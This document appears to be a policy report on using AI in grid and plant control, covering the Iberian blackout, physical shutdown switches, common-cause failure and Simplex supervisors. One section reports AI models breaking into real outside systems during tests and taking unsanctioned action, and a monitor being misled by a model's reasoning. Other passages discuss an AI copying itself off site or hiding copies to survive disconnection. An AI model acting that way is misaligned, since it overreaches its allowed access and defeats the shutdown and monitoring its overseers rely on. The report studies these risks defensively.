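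After retraining a model, engineers also have to repeat at least some of the checks, because the new model may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. At Yokkaichi, staff can go back to the previous model if a new one performs poorly. Engineers can also add a runtime supervisor, a simple verified component that can override the controller, to limit the damage from a bad command.

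### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about a minute and a half of the first disconnections. It was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage, and it is a hard test for the idea that better software could have kept the grid running. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

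Solar and wind supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day. Nearly all the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Two oscillations in power and voltage appeared in the half-hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. These steps also raised the voltage.

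| Time | What happened | Conventional measure that could have helped | What a better prediction could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Operators damped two oscillations and raised the voltage as a side effect | More and better-tuned stabilisers on large generators | A warning that the grid was losing its voltage margin |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power | Voltage control by renewable plants, automatic reactors, slower changes in output | Very little, unless it came several minutes earlier |
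| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | About 2,000 MW of wind and solar disconnected in three stages | Fast voltage control and correct protection settings | Nothing that operators could have acted on in 21 seconds |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with Europe and collapsed | Emergency plans that respond to voltage as well as frequency | Nothing |

The cut in output in the second row raised the voltage because plants with a fixed power factor absorb less reactive power when they generate less real power. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power, so Albustami and Taha estimate that a 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. At 12:32:57 protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, which was delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage rose further and more plants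 disconnected, each removing more absorption.

#### Voltage control and protection settings

Most of the remedies were ordinary equipment and rules. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time to connect the rest. According to Bialek, about half of France's shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Several conventional power stations in Spain also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and paid no penalty for it. Portugal, where renewable plants above 1 MW help to control voltage, had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought down its grid.

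The panel's simulations support this explanation. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, they showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more rotating mass in the generators would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

Protection settings also mattered. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within even Portugal's stricter limit of 420. The relay measured the 220-kilovolt side, where the transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage relatively higher, and it tripped without delay. At other plants, engineers had set the overvoltage protection to trip below the voltage that the rules required plants to withstand. The panel could not establish why some stations disconnected.

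Albustami and Taha tried several remedies on their synthetic grid after adjusting it to resemble Spain's condition that day. The synthetic grid is useful for comparing the remedies, although it is not a model of the Spanish grid and its voltages rose more slowly than Spain's did.

| Change to the simulated grid | First renewable plant trips | Area separates from the rest of the grid |
|---|---|---|
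| None | 15.2 s | 19.2 s |
| Larger gap between plant voltages and relay settings (4% instead of 1%) | 79.5 s | 81.7 s |
| No overvoltage relays at the plants | Never | 84.2 s |
| Renewable plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | Never | Never |

The larger gap gave about a minute of extra time. Removing the relays stopped the plants from tripping, but small solar installations still disconnected and the area eventually separated, although it survived on its own. Only voltage control by the renewable plants prevented both the trips and the separation, and voltages still peaked just under the relay setting. Correct settings alone would probably not have prevented the blackout in Spain, though they could have given slower controls more time. This kind of voltage control runs on fixed logic inside the inverter, so all three versions of the rule would allow it.

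#### What prediction could have changed

The best opportunity for prediction was between 12:22, when the second oscillation ended, and 12:32. The voltage was within limits then, and an ordinary check would have found nothing wrong. A warning of a possible cascade might have led operators to connect more reactors or hold back plants that were about to cut their output. The operators had already ordered another conventional power station to start, but it did not connect in time.

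That warning would have been hard to produce with ML. At Granada the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, and even after months of investigation the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of the rise. A predictor trained on simulations from such models would have greatly underestimated the increase. Historical data would not have corrected this, because Europe had never had a cascade like this one. Operators also could not see the rooftop solar systems that were disconnecting, or the voltages inside many plants, and a learned model would have lacked the same data.

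Some of the missing information needed no prediction. pv magazine reports that operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and the amount generators were supplying. A program can calculate that gap by subtraction. Albustami and Taha's screening method, which also uses no ML, identified the event that started the cascade on their synthetic grid. In Spain, however, the method would have needed relay settings that even the investigators had difficulty collecting.

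A learned controller for load shedding might have made the blackout in Spain worse. Disconnecting customers helps when voltage or frequency is too low. During the blackout, frequency was falling while voltage was too high, and the automatic load shedding triggered by the low frequency pushed voltage up further. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. A controller like PNNL's, trained on low voltage after short circuits and able only to shed load, could not have helped.

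A ban on ML probably would not have caused any part of this blackout, and it is unclear whether ML would have prevented any of it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable". Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025 and has since added further rules.

The next failure may be harder to prevent by known methods. Investigators traced the first oscillation to the controls of a power-electronic converter, and Bialek argues that engineers do not yet understand how thousands of inverters behave together on one grid. Bialek wants data scientists to join the research because many of the problems are hard to solve analytically. ML could help engineers find dangerous interactions offline and then remove them by changing the fixed settings of inverters and stabilisers. Versions B and C would allow this,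 but Version A, read strictly, would bar engineers from using a learned model's findings to change how the equipment runs, even after confirming them by conventional simulation.

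## What a shutdown path independent of AI is worth

The chemical plant at Yokkaichi keeps its shutdown equipment separate from the learned controller. If both ran on one computer, a fault or an intruder could open a valve too far and also disable the automatic shutdown that should follow. A shutdown path independent of AI prevents this, because a faulty or hostile controller cannot disable it. The benefit is harder to measure than a forecast error, because the emergencies that would reveal it are rare and the worst have never happened.

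### Stopping the plant and stopping the computers

In an AI emergency, people may need to stop equipment that AI controls, or cut power to the computers that run the AI. A hand switch that closes a refinery's fuel valve stops the refinery, but the model keeps running in a data centre that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Cutting power to the data centre stops the model there but leaves the refinery without its controller, so fixed logic or operators have to take over.

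Data centres are hard to switch off from outside because their owners build them to survive power cuts. Batteries typically power the computers for several minutes while diesel generators start. On 10 July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused repeated voltage dips, and data centres drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid switched almost at once to backup supplies that could keep their computers running. If a utility opened a data centre's breaker to stop an AI, the site would respond in much the same way, and the AI could keep running until somebody also stopped the generators.

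Texas already requires equipment that can cut off new data centres, although legislators designed the rule for power shortages. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), utilities must be able to curtail a customer connected at transmission voltage when ERCOT orders load shedding, and must install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. The rule covers loads connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Utility Dive describes a separate, voluntary programme for loads of 75 MW or more, but ERCOT must give those customers at least 24 hours' notice, which is too slow for a sudden AI emergency.

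On 23 July 2026 the state's utility commission applied the law to a data centre that will share a connection with a wind farm. The data centre must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, through a physical breaker if necessary, according to Utility Dive. The law firm White & Case reports that the commission put ERCOT's operating requirements ahead of concerns about the data centre's hardware.

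This power would be only partly useful against a dangerous AI:

- ERCOT can use it when the grid is in trouble, but not because a model has become dangerous while electricity is plentiful.
- Data centres that connected before 2026 fall outside the rule on new equipment.
- Under another provision, ERCOT may have large sites with enough backup generation either run it or curtail their load, so the computers can stay on.
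- The law does not require the disconnection equipment to work without the utility's control software.

Thirty minutes is quick for a grid operator, but a one-terabyte model could be copied off the site over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. Officials would therefore probably want to cut the site's network connection first.

Disconnecting many data centres at once would create a different danger. If Texas disconnected 5 GW of data centres while its generators held 200 gigawatt-seconds of rotating energy, grid frequency would start to rise at 0.75 Hz per second. If it rose too far, protection would disconnect power plants. Operators would have to disconnect the sites in stages while plants reduced output. Shutting down the computers safely therefore requires working grid controls, which is one reason to keep those controls independent of the AI that people are trying to stop.

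### How common causes weaken a second safeguard

Engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability p when needed, and that a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. Each safeguard then has a probability of (1−β)p of failing for its own reasons, and there is a probability of βp that both fail together:

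P(both fail) ≈ ((1−β)p)² + βp

With p = 0.01, a small β changes the result a great deal:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both fail | About one time in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

When β is 0.1, more than 90% of double failures have a common cause. A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the common cause would usually disable it too. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would only bring the risk back to about 0.0001, which two ordinary safeguards achieve if they are fully independent.

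Common causes include a shared sensor, a shared battery, a software bug in two identical relays, and a technician who loads the same wrong setting into both. For accidental failures, the guidance in IEC 61508 gives β values of roughly 0.5% to 10%, depending on the equipment and how well engineers have separated it. Two learned models would probably do worse if they shared training data, since both would tend to fail in conditions missing from that data.

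An adversary is a much more serious common cause. An intruder who has disabled one safeguard will look for the next, and can wait until both are disabled before causing damage, whereas a corroded contact in one relay does not corrode the contacts in another. If the same network and passwords give access to both safeguards, β approaches 1 and the second safeguard adds almost no protection. p also rises, because it becomes the chance that a determined intruder succeeds, which cannot be estimated from records of ordinary equipment failures.

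Suppose that an intruder has a 50% chance of taking over a plant's controller. If the shutdown system is on the same network, an intruder who gets that far might have a 90% chance of disabling it as well, for a 45% chance of defeating both. If disabling the shutdown system requires someone on site, the chance might be 1%, and the total falls to 0.5%. A rough calculation for an accident that costs $1 billion shows how this compares with ordinary failures:

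| | Ordinary failures | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed frequency | One dangerous event in 10 years | One serious attempt in 1,000 years |
| Both safeguards fail, poorly separated | 0.0011 (β = 0.1) | 0.45 |
| Both safeguards fail, well separated | 0.0002 (β = 0.01) | 0.005 |
| Average loss avoided by separation | About $88,000 a year | About $445,000 a year |

All the inputs are illustrative. With these numbers, attacks account for more of the value than accidents if a plant faces a serious attempt more often than about once in 5,000 years. The figure also treats each plant separately. An AI that attacked many plants sharing the same equipment on the same day could do far more damage than the same number of isolated accidents, because repair crews and spare parts would run out.

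### Ukraine in 2015 and Triton in 2017

People have already attacked both control rooms and safety systems. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to substations, so operators could not reclose the breakers from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months.

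The attack made the remote controls useless, but the companies could still restore power by hand because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still had crews who could use them. The crews used those controls to restore power, not to shut anything down. A utility without enough field staff would have taken longer.

In 2017, intruders attacked the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found that the intruders already had reliable access to the ordinary control system and could probably have stopped the plant from there. The intruders went on to an engineering workstation that could program the safety controllers, and used malware now called Triton to change the controllers' memory.

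Each controller contained three processors that voted, but voting gives little protection against an attacker who can load the same malicious code into all three. In August 2017 a consistency check between the processors failed, the controllers shut the plant down safely, and investigators then found the malware. No explosion or toxic release occurred, so Triton is evidence that an attacker can reach both control and protection in the same plant, but not that these attackers could have caused the disaster they were apparently preparing for.

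A physical key on each controller was meant to prevent remote reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Even in the correct position, the key gave limited protection, because the controller's own software read the position and Triton could keep working after someone turned the key back.

None of this equipment used ML, which supports the objection that AI-free software can still be hacked. Control equipment is also slow to improve. *Cyber escape rooms*, from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, quotes a federal training manager as saying that industrial control systems "can go on for decades with no upgrade paths". A ban on ML would leave their old flaws in place.

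### What AI systems have done so far

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. It judged that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence that their surroundings were real. They kept to their assigned task, did not work with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done.

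Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation was supposed to hold whatever the model did, and the people relying on it did not know that it had failed. When the company checked whether its AI monitors would have caught the behaviour, its live blocking monitors reliably did. However, some monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Unlike a pressure switch, a monitor that relies on the controller's own account of events shares a cause of failure with the controller.

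Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic's, reached real systems in tests over the summer, and that most of the models involved got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that in an incident of its own, agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Martin adds that by late September nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes.

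AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a range that AISI describes as focused on operational technology, in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of the model had failed on that range. The networks in those tests were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

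AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the December results, from a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model, which succeeded in all 12 runs. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many times against many companies.

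But the test made the models' job easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start. Taking over a company network is also a different task from disabling a shutdown controller, though Triton's operators needed that kind of access before they could reach one.

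A real attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, got less far. An unknown intruder broke into the utility's office network in January 2026, then used commercial AI models for much of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reports that one of the models identified a server that could lead to the control systems and tried to log in to it. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. The company also said it had not observed attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure.

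The observed record includes people attacking a safety system and AI models breaking into ordinary computers. No public case appears to show an AI disabling an emergency shutdown system or resisting an attempt to disconnect it from infrastructure. The possibility is inferred from rapidly improving test results and the weakness of old control equipment. In November 2026, *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. That is a forecast, but a new shutdown system can take years to design and install, so owners who wait for a first case before starting would probably finish too late to prevent another.

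### A switch that software cannot override

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that all large energy generation and distribution should keep "human-controlled physical rapid shutdown that cannot be bypassed through cyber means alone", and that restarting should require two people and physical proof of identity. This condition addresses hacking more directly than a ban on ML does. It is one example from a list that Gruetzemacher wants experts to extend and refine. The list is meant to keep a loss of control over AI reversible, even if reversing it is extremely costly.

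| Shutdown path | Uses ML | What an intruder needs to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that trips a breaker | Yes | Access to the model, its inputs or its network |
| Relay that accepts new settings remotely | No | Network access and a password |
| Safety controller with a key that its software reads | No | Network access and a key in the wrong position, or a flaw in the software |
| Hand switch wired directly to the breaker's trip coil | No | Someone on site |

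Version C of the rule would bar only the learned model. The hand switch would satisfy Gruetzemacher's condition, even at a plant where a learned controller ran everything else. A regulator who cares mainly about hostile AI would gain more from requiring the hand switch than from removing ML, although removing ML from protection also guards against a model that is wrong but not hostile.

A shutdown that is both rapid and physical is difficult to achieve on a grid. Substations usually have no staff, so a crew may need an hour to reach one, and Texas alone has about 1,250 generating units. A utility could run dedicated wiring from a staffed control room to its most important breakers, but it would have to keep that wiring away from networked equipment along the whole route. Large data centres are easier to shut down this way because there are far fewer of them, they normally have staff on site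 at all hours, and one set of switches could disconnect both the grid supply and the backup generators.

Gruetzemacher also argues that circuit breakers for AI emergencies should fail safe, so that they disconnect if someone compromises them. This suits the power supply to a data centre, where a false trip mostly costs money, but it would be dangerous on transmission lines. If every line opened whenever its shutdown signal disappeared, an intruder could black out a region by blocking the signal. Grid engineers normally do the opposite, using breakers that need power from a station battery to trip and otherwise stay closed.

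Requiring two people on site to restart equipment would stop a hostile AI from switching it back on, but it could also slow recovery after an ordinary blackout. Ukraine's crews restored power in hours partly because they could close breakers as soon as they arrived. A strict rule might be acceptable for data centres and a few large plants, but it would be hard to justify for thousands of substations.

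### The harm of cutting power

Shutting down a grid can kill people. Texas attributed 246 deaths, many from hypothermia, to the winter storm of February 2021, when some homes lost power for days. Epidemiologists estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City during the much shorter blackout of August 2003. A deliberate national shutdown could be far worse, because hospital generators typically have fuel for only a few days, and water pumps and phone networks would also begin to fail.

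Gruetzemacher accepts this and ranks responses by the damage they do. The mildest affect at most one data centre, more severe ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most severe cut power and industrial production. An incident should justify a response only if it threatens at least as much harm as the response would cause. Automatic triggers suit accidents that stop once people disconnect the systems involved, but Gruetzemacher considers such triggers generally unsuitable for cutting power because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

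A simple inequality shows why a selective switch is so valuable. Officials should order a shutdown if

qrL > D

where q is the probability that the threat is real, r is the chance that the shutdown stops it, L is the harm it would otherwise cause, and D is the harm done by the shutdown. Suppose that L is a million deaths. If a national blackout would kill 5,000 people and had a 50% chance of working, officials would need to be at least 1% sure that the threat was real. If disconnecting only data centres would kill 50 people and had just a 10% chance of working, the threshold would be 0.05%. Officials could act on much weaker evidence, and therefore earlier.

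The selective switch is less likely to work because the AI may have spread. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated system could hide copies on consumer devices, out of reach of any data-centre breaker, and start again once power returned. People would have to find and remove those copies before restoring power, and after a national blackout that search could take longer than the hospitals' fuel lasts. The spread that would make a selective disconnection fail would therefore also make a general blackout more dangerous, so a blackout is a poor plan even if it is technically possible.

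Officials also have to decide in time. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They add that containment may not work if an AI gains substantial control over resources before anyone detects the danger. The Texas order has a definite trigger because ERCOT already has rules for declaring a grid emergency. Officials have no comparable rule for when a model's behaviour justifies disconnecting its data centre, so they might open the breaker too late even if it works.

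Gruetzemacher suggests that credible shutdown plans could also deter an AI system considering whether to seize control. Nobody has tested this, so counting it as part of a switch's value would be unwise.

### Keeping a rarely used path working

A switch that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. If hidden faults appear at a constant rate of λ per year and a test every T years finds and repairs them, the average probability that the switch does not work is about λT/2. With one hidden fault every 50 years on average, yearly testing gives an average of 0.01, the value of p in the earlier example. Testing every 10 years gives an average of about 0.09, and the probability rises to about 0.18 just before each test.

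Fully testing a shutdown path is inconvenient because it shuts equipment down. Engineers can test much of the path in parts, for example by checking the wiring and the trip coil while another breaker carries the load. A data centre can do a complete test during planned maintenance, with the backup generators disconnected as well. This would also show whether the computers stop, which testing the grid breaker alone cannot show.

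Partial tests of a shutdown path can miss a dependence on the system that has failed. When Facebook's network went down on 4 October 2021, the outage also broke many of the internal tools its engineers would normally have used to repair it, and they had to go to the data centres. A shutdown crew could have the same trouble if its phones, door locks or instructions relied on a network the AI controlled. The best way to find out is to switch those systems off during an exercise and have the crew stop the equipment without them.

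Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises for their escalation procedures. Infrastructure operators can also rehearse, using real equipment. Computer Weekly reports that the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, has built a working power-generation system with real industrial controllers for NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise, in which 16 teams must defend it against live attack. Managers also need to schedule time for operators to practise running the plant without its AI.

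## Designs that let AI control within fixed limits

An owner with a working shutdown path still has to decide how much control to give AI the rest of the time. The four designs in the table give it progressively more authority.

| Design | What the AI does | What moves the equipment | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | An operator | Barred | Allowed | Allowed, except for emergency disconnection |
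| Offline design | Proposes settings in advance | Fixed logic | Barred | Allowed if a person loads them | Allowed, but protection settings need checks without ML |
| Bounded setpoints | Chooses targets within limits | A conventional controller | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Supervised control | Sends commands directly | The AI, until a supervisor replaces its commands | Barred | Barred | Allowed if the shutdown path is separate |

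### Advice to an operator

Most grid operators that use ML already use it for advice. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to help manage the grid, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. Using AI for advice keeps nearly all the value of better forecasts and plans, because operators have minutes or hours to make those decisions. If the tool fails, operators can carry on as long as they still know how to decide without it.

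The usual failure is that operators approve recommendations without checking them. Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations a day, two of them dangerous, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. An operator who is also running a grid will check some and approve the rest, and after 99 good recommendations in a row has little reason to suspect the next one. An operator who approves everything lets both dangerous actions through, just as if the model had direct control.

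Control rooms can reduce this risk by asking for approval only where a mistake would be serious. They could also test operators with deliberately bad recommendations, as long as software blocks any that an operator approves. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert fake images of weapons to keep screeners alert.

Vigilance doesn't help when an emergency is over before a person can act. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under 10 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a recorded voice told the pilot to pull up and the instructor called three times over the radio, but the pilot could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main wave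 of disconnections in Spain's 2025 blackout took 21 seconds, which was also too fast for anyone to act on advice.

### Settings designed offline

A model can also search thousands of possible settings in a simulator before the equipment runs. Engineers verify the best ones, and a technician loads them into a relay, governor or inverter. The equipment then runs on fixed logic and keeps working if the model becomes unavailable. This design keeps most of the benefit of using AI where good settings rarely change, but the equipment cannot adapt to conditions that nobody studied.

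Suppose a model recommends a relay pickup of 600 A for a feeder. The smallest short-circuit current in all the arrangements it analyzed was 900 A, and engineers confirm the result. Two years later, a crew takes a transformer out for repair and supplies the feeder by a longer route, on which a fault at the far end draws only 550 A. The relay works as set, but it does not trip because the current is below its pickup.

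Engineers can guard against this by recording the range of conditions they studied and adding a fixed check that raises an alarm outside it. For a feeder, much of that range is a list of breaker positions. But breaker positions would not reveal a software update that changes how much current a solar farm's inverters supply to a fault. The problem is harder if the check uses ML. The National Academies found that learned detectors of unfamiliar conditions also make errors, and that their validity depends on assumptions engineers cannot test before deployment.

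Repeating the study more often narrows the gap. But if the settings changed every day, nobody would have time to verify them by hand. The design would become a slow form of direct control, and safety would depend on the checking software. Engineers also need to keep the ability to calculate safe settings without the model, or they would be stuck with the old ones when the grid changed.

### Setpoints inside hard limits

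In many plants a conventional controller moves the valve and an operator chooses the target, or setpoint. AI can choose the setpoint instead, within limits that it cannot change. The conventional controller then uses

s = min(s_max, max(s_min, s_AI))

where s_AI is the AI's choice. If the limits on a reactor's temperature are 80°C and 90°C and the AI sends 140°C, the controller aims for 90°C. Engineers usually limit the rate of change as well, for example to 0.5°C a minute. These limits protect the plant only if they sit in equipment that the AI has no means of reprogramming.

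The limits don't reduce the gain when the best temperature is between 80°C and 90°C, so this design can keep most of it. If the AI stops, the controller keeps running, but it needs a sensible default target because the AI's last target may no longer suit the conditions.

Limits on individual devices can still permit a dangerous combination of commands. Suppose an AI system controlled 100 batteries on the Texas grid, each allowed to charge or discharge at up to 20 MW. If it switched them all from discharging to charging at full power at once, every command would be within its limit, but the grid would lose 4,000 MW, considerably more than the output of the two reactors at the South Texas Project. If the grid had 200 gigawatt-seconds of rotating energy, its frequency would start to fall at 0.6 Hz per second.

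A ramp limit of 2 MW a minute on each battery would spread the change over 20 minutes, giving dispatch time to compensate. It would also stop a hostile system from making the grid oscillate by rapidly raising and lowering the targets, since no battery's output could change by more than 0.1 MW in two seconds. The batteries' own fixed response to frequency would have to be exempt, because it must act almost at once.

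### Direct control under a supervisor

Fixed limits have to suit the worst case. An inlet valve can safely be wide open when a tank is nearly empty, but not when it is nearly full. A runtime supervisor allows more freedom by adjusting the limit to the state of the plant. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). It has three parts:

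- The advanced controller performs well, but engineers cannot prove that it is safe. Here it is a learned model.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and usually performs less well.
- The decision module determines which of the two controls the plant.

Engineers verify the backup and the decision module because they cannot yet verify most learned models to the standard they need. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' study, says in *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that ML researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. Simplex also makes retraining easier because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the advanced controller.

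The design depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the backup can take over from there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

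#### A tank that must not overflow

For example, a water tank might have a base of 10 square metres and overflow at a depth of 5 metres. The inlet can deliver 100 litres a second, which raises the level by 1 centimetre a second if nothing flows out. A learned controller sets the inlet valve, which takes 60 seconds to close from fully open. The backup can only close the valve.

The water keeps rising while the valve closes. If the level is rising at v metres per second when the backup takes over, it will rise another 3,000v² metres. The square appears because a wider opening both lets in more water and takes longer to close, much as a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. A level of h metres is therefore recoverable if

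h + 3,000v² ≤ 5

When the level is 4.80 metres and the valve is fully open, v is 0.01 and the level would rise to 5.10 metres, overflowing the tank. With the valve half open, the level would stop at about 4.88 metres.

The supervisor runs through the same steps every five seconds:

1. The level gauge and the valve send their readings to both controllers, and each calculates a command.
2. The decision module calculates the highest level and inflow that the learned controller's command could produce before the next check.
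3. It adds the further rise while the backup closes the valve, and 5 centimetres for error in the gauge.
4. If the total is below 5 metres, the valve follows the learned controller. Otherwise, the backup closes it.

With the valve fully open, the level can rise 5 centimetres before the next check and another 30 while the valve closes. Adding the gauge error gives a margin of 40 centimetres, so the backup takes over at 4.60 metres. With the valve half open, the learned controller can keep control up to about 4.82 metres, which allows for the valve opening further before the next check.

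The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returned control as soon as the level fell below 4.60 metres, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module instead waits until the system has had time to settle under the backup controller.

#### What a wider margin costs

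Suppose the level in a tank must stay above 1 metre, and a learned controller saves money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap. Each extra precaution gives the controller less freedom to choose when to fill it.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Backup takes over at | Usable storage |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes in 60 seconds, gauge is within 5 cm, check every 5 seconds | 4.60 m | 36 m³ |
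| Valve may take 120 seconds | 4.30 m | 33 m³ |
| Gauge may be wrong by 20 cm | 4.15 m | 31.5 m³ |
| Supervisor checks only once a minute | 3.60 m | 26 m³ |

The most cautious design gives up 28% of the storage, and so loses a good part of the saving. But a narrow margin is safe only while its assumptions hold. If the valve has become stiff and takes 90 seconds to close, a supervisor that switches at 4.60 metres can let the level reach 5.10 metres. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn more generally in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change how the plant behaves, so the original backup may no longer work.

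Needless interventions are also risky, because people may switch off a supervisor that annoys them. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Engineers therefore aimed for it to act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

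#### Evidence from simulated grids

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested Simplex on a 480-volt solar inverter in an industry-standard simulator. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. A neural network brought it to the target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the conventional droop controller used as the backup.

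To test the supervisor, they replaced the network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. The supervisor switched to the backup at 492.1 volts on average, just below the limit of 494.4 volts and about three time steps (roughly 9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed it. The safety margin therefore restricted the network very little. Switching also sacrificed little performance, since the backup was only about 35 milliseconds slower, but this means the AI adds little over the backup.

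A whole grid is much harder to supervise because it has to keep balancing supply and demand every second, whereas a tank can close its valve, a car can stop and an aircraft can fly in circles. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a small experiment with a supervisor that simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with no action if it would overload a line. After a line outage, the learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps without the supervisor and 158 with it. Even with the supervisor, the most heavily loaded line reached an average of 114% of its limit, probably because doing nothing does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. A version with an added planning layer lasted all 200 steps. On a larger grid without forced outages, every version lasted all 200 steps, even those with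 no supervisor, so that test provides little evidence about the supervisor's value.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic can be no better than engineers' knowledge of which states the backup can recover from. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can calculate these states in advance for simple systems, but that the methods scale badly. For complex systems, the supervisor can simulate the backup's response while the plant runs. But one simulation took 15 to 18 seconds on the synthetic 2,000-bus grid used to study the Iberian blackout, too slow to check a command every few seconds. For now, Simplex looks much more practical for an inverter, a battery or a tank than for a national grid.

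### When the supervisor shares the AI's faults

If the gauge on the water tank sticks at 4.20 metres, the learned controller, the backup and the decision module all receive the same wrong level, so the supervisor never switches to the backup. With the valve fully open, the tank overflows 80 seconds later. The mathematical proof is still correct, but it applies only when the gauge reading is accurate.

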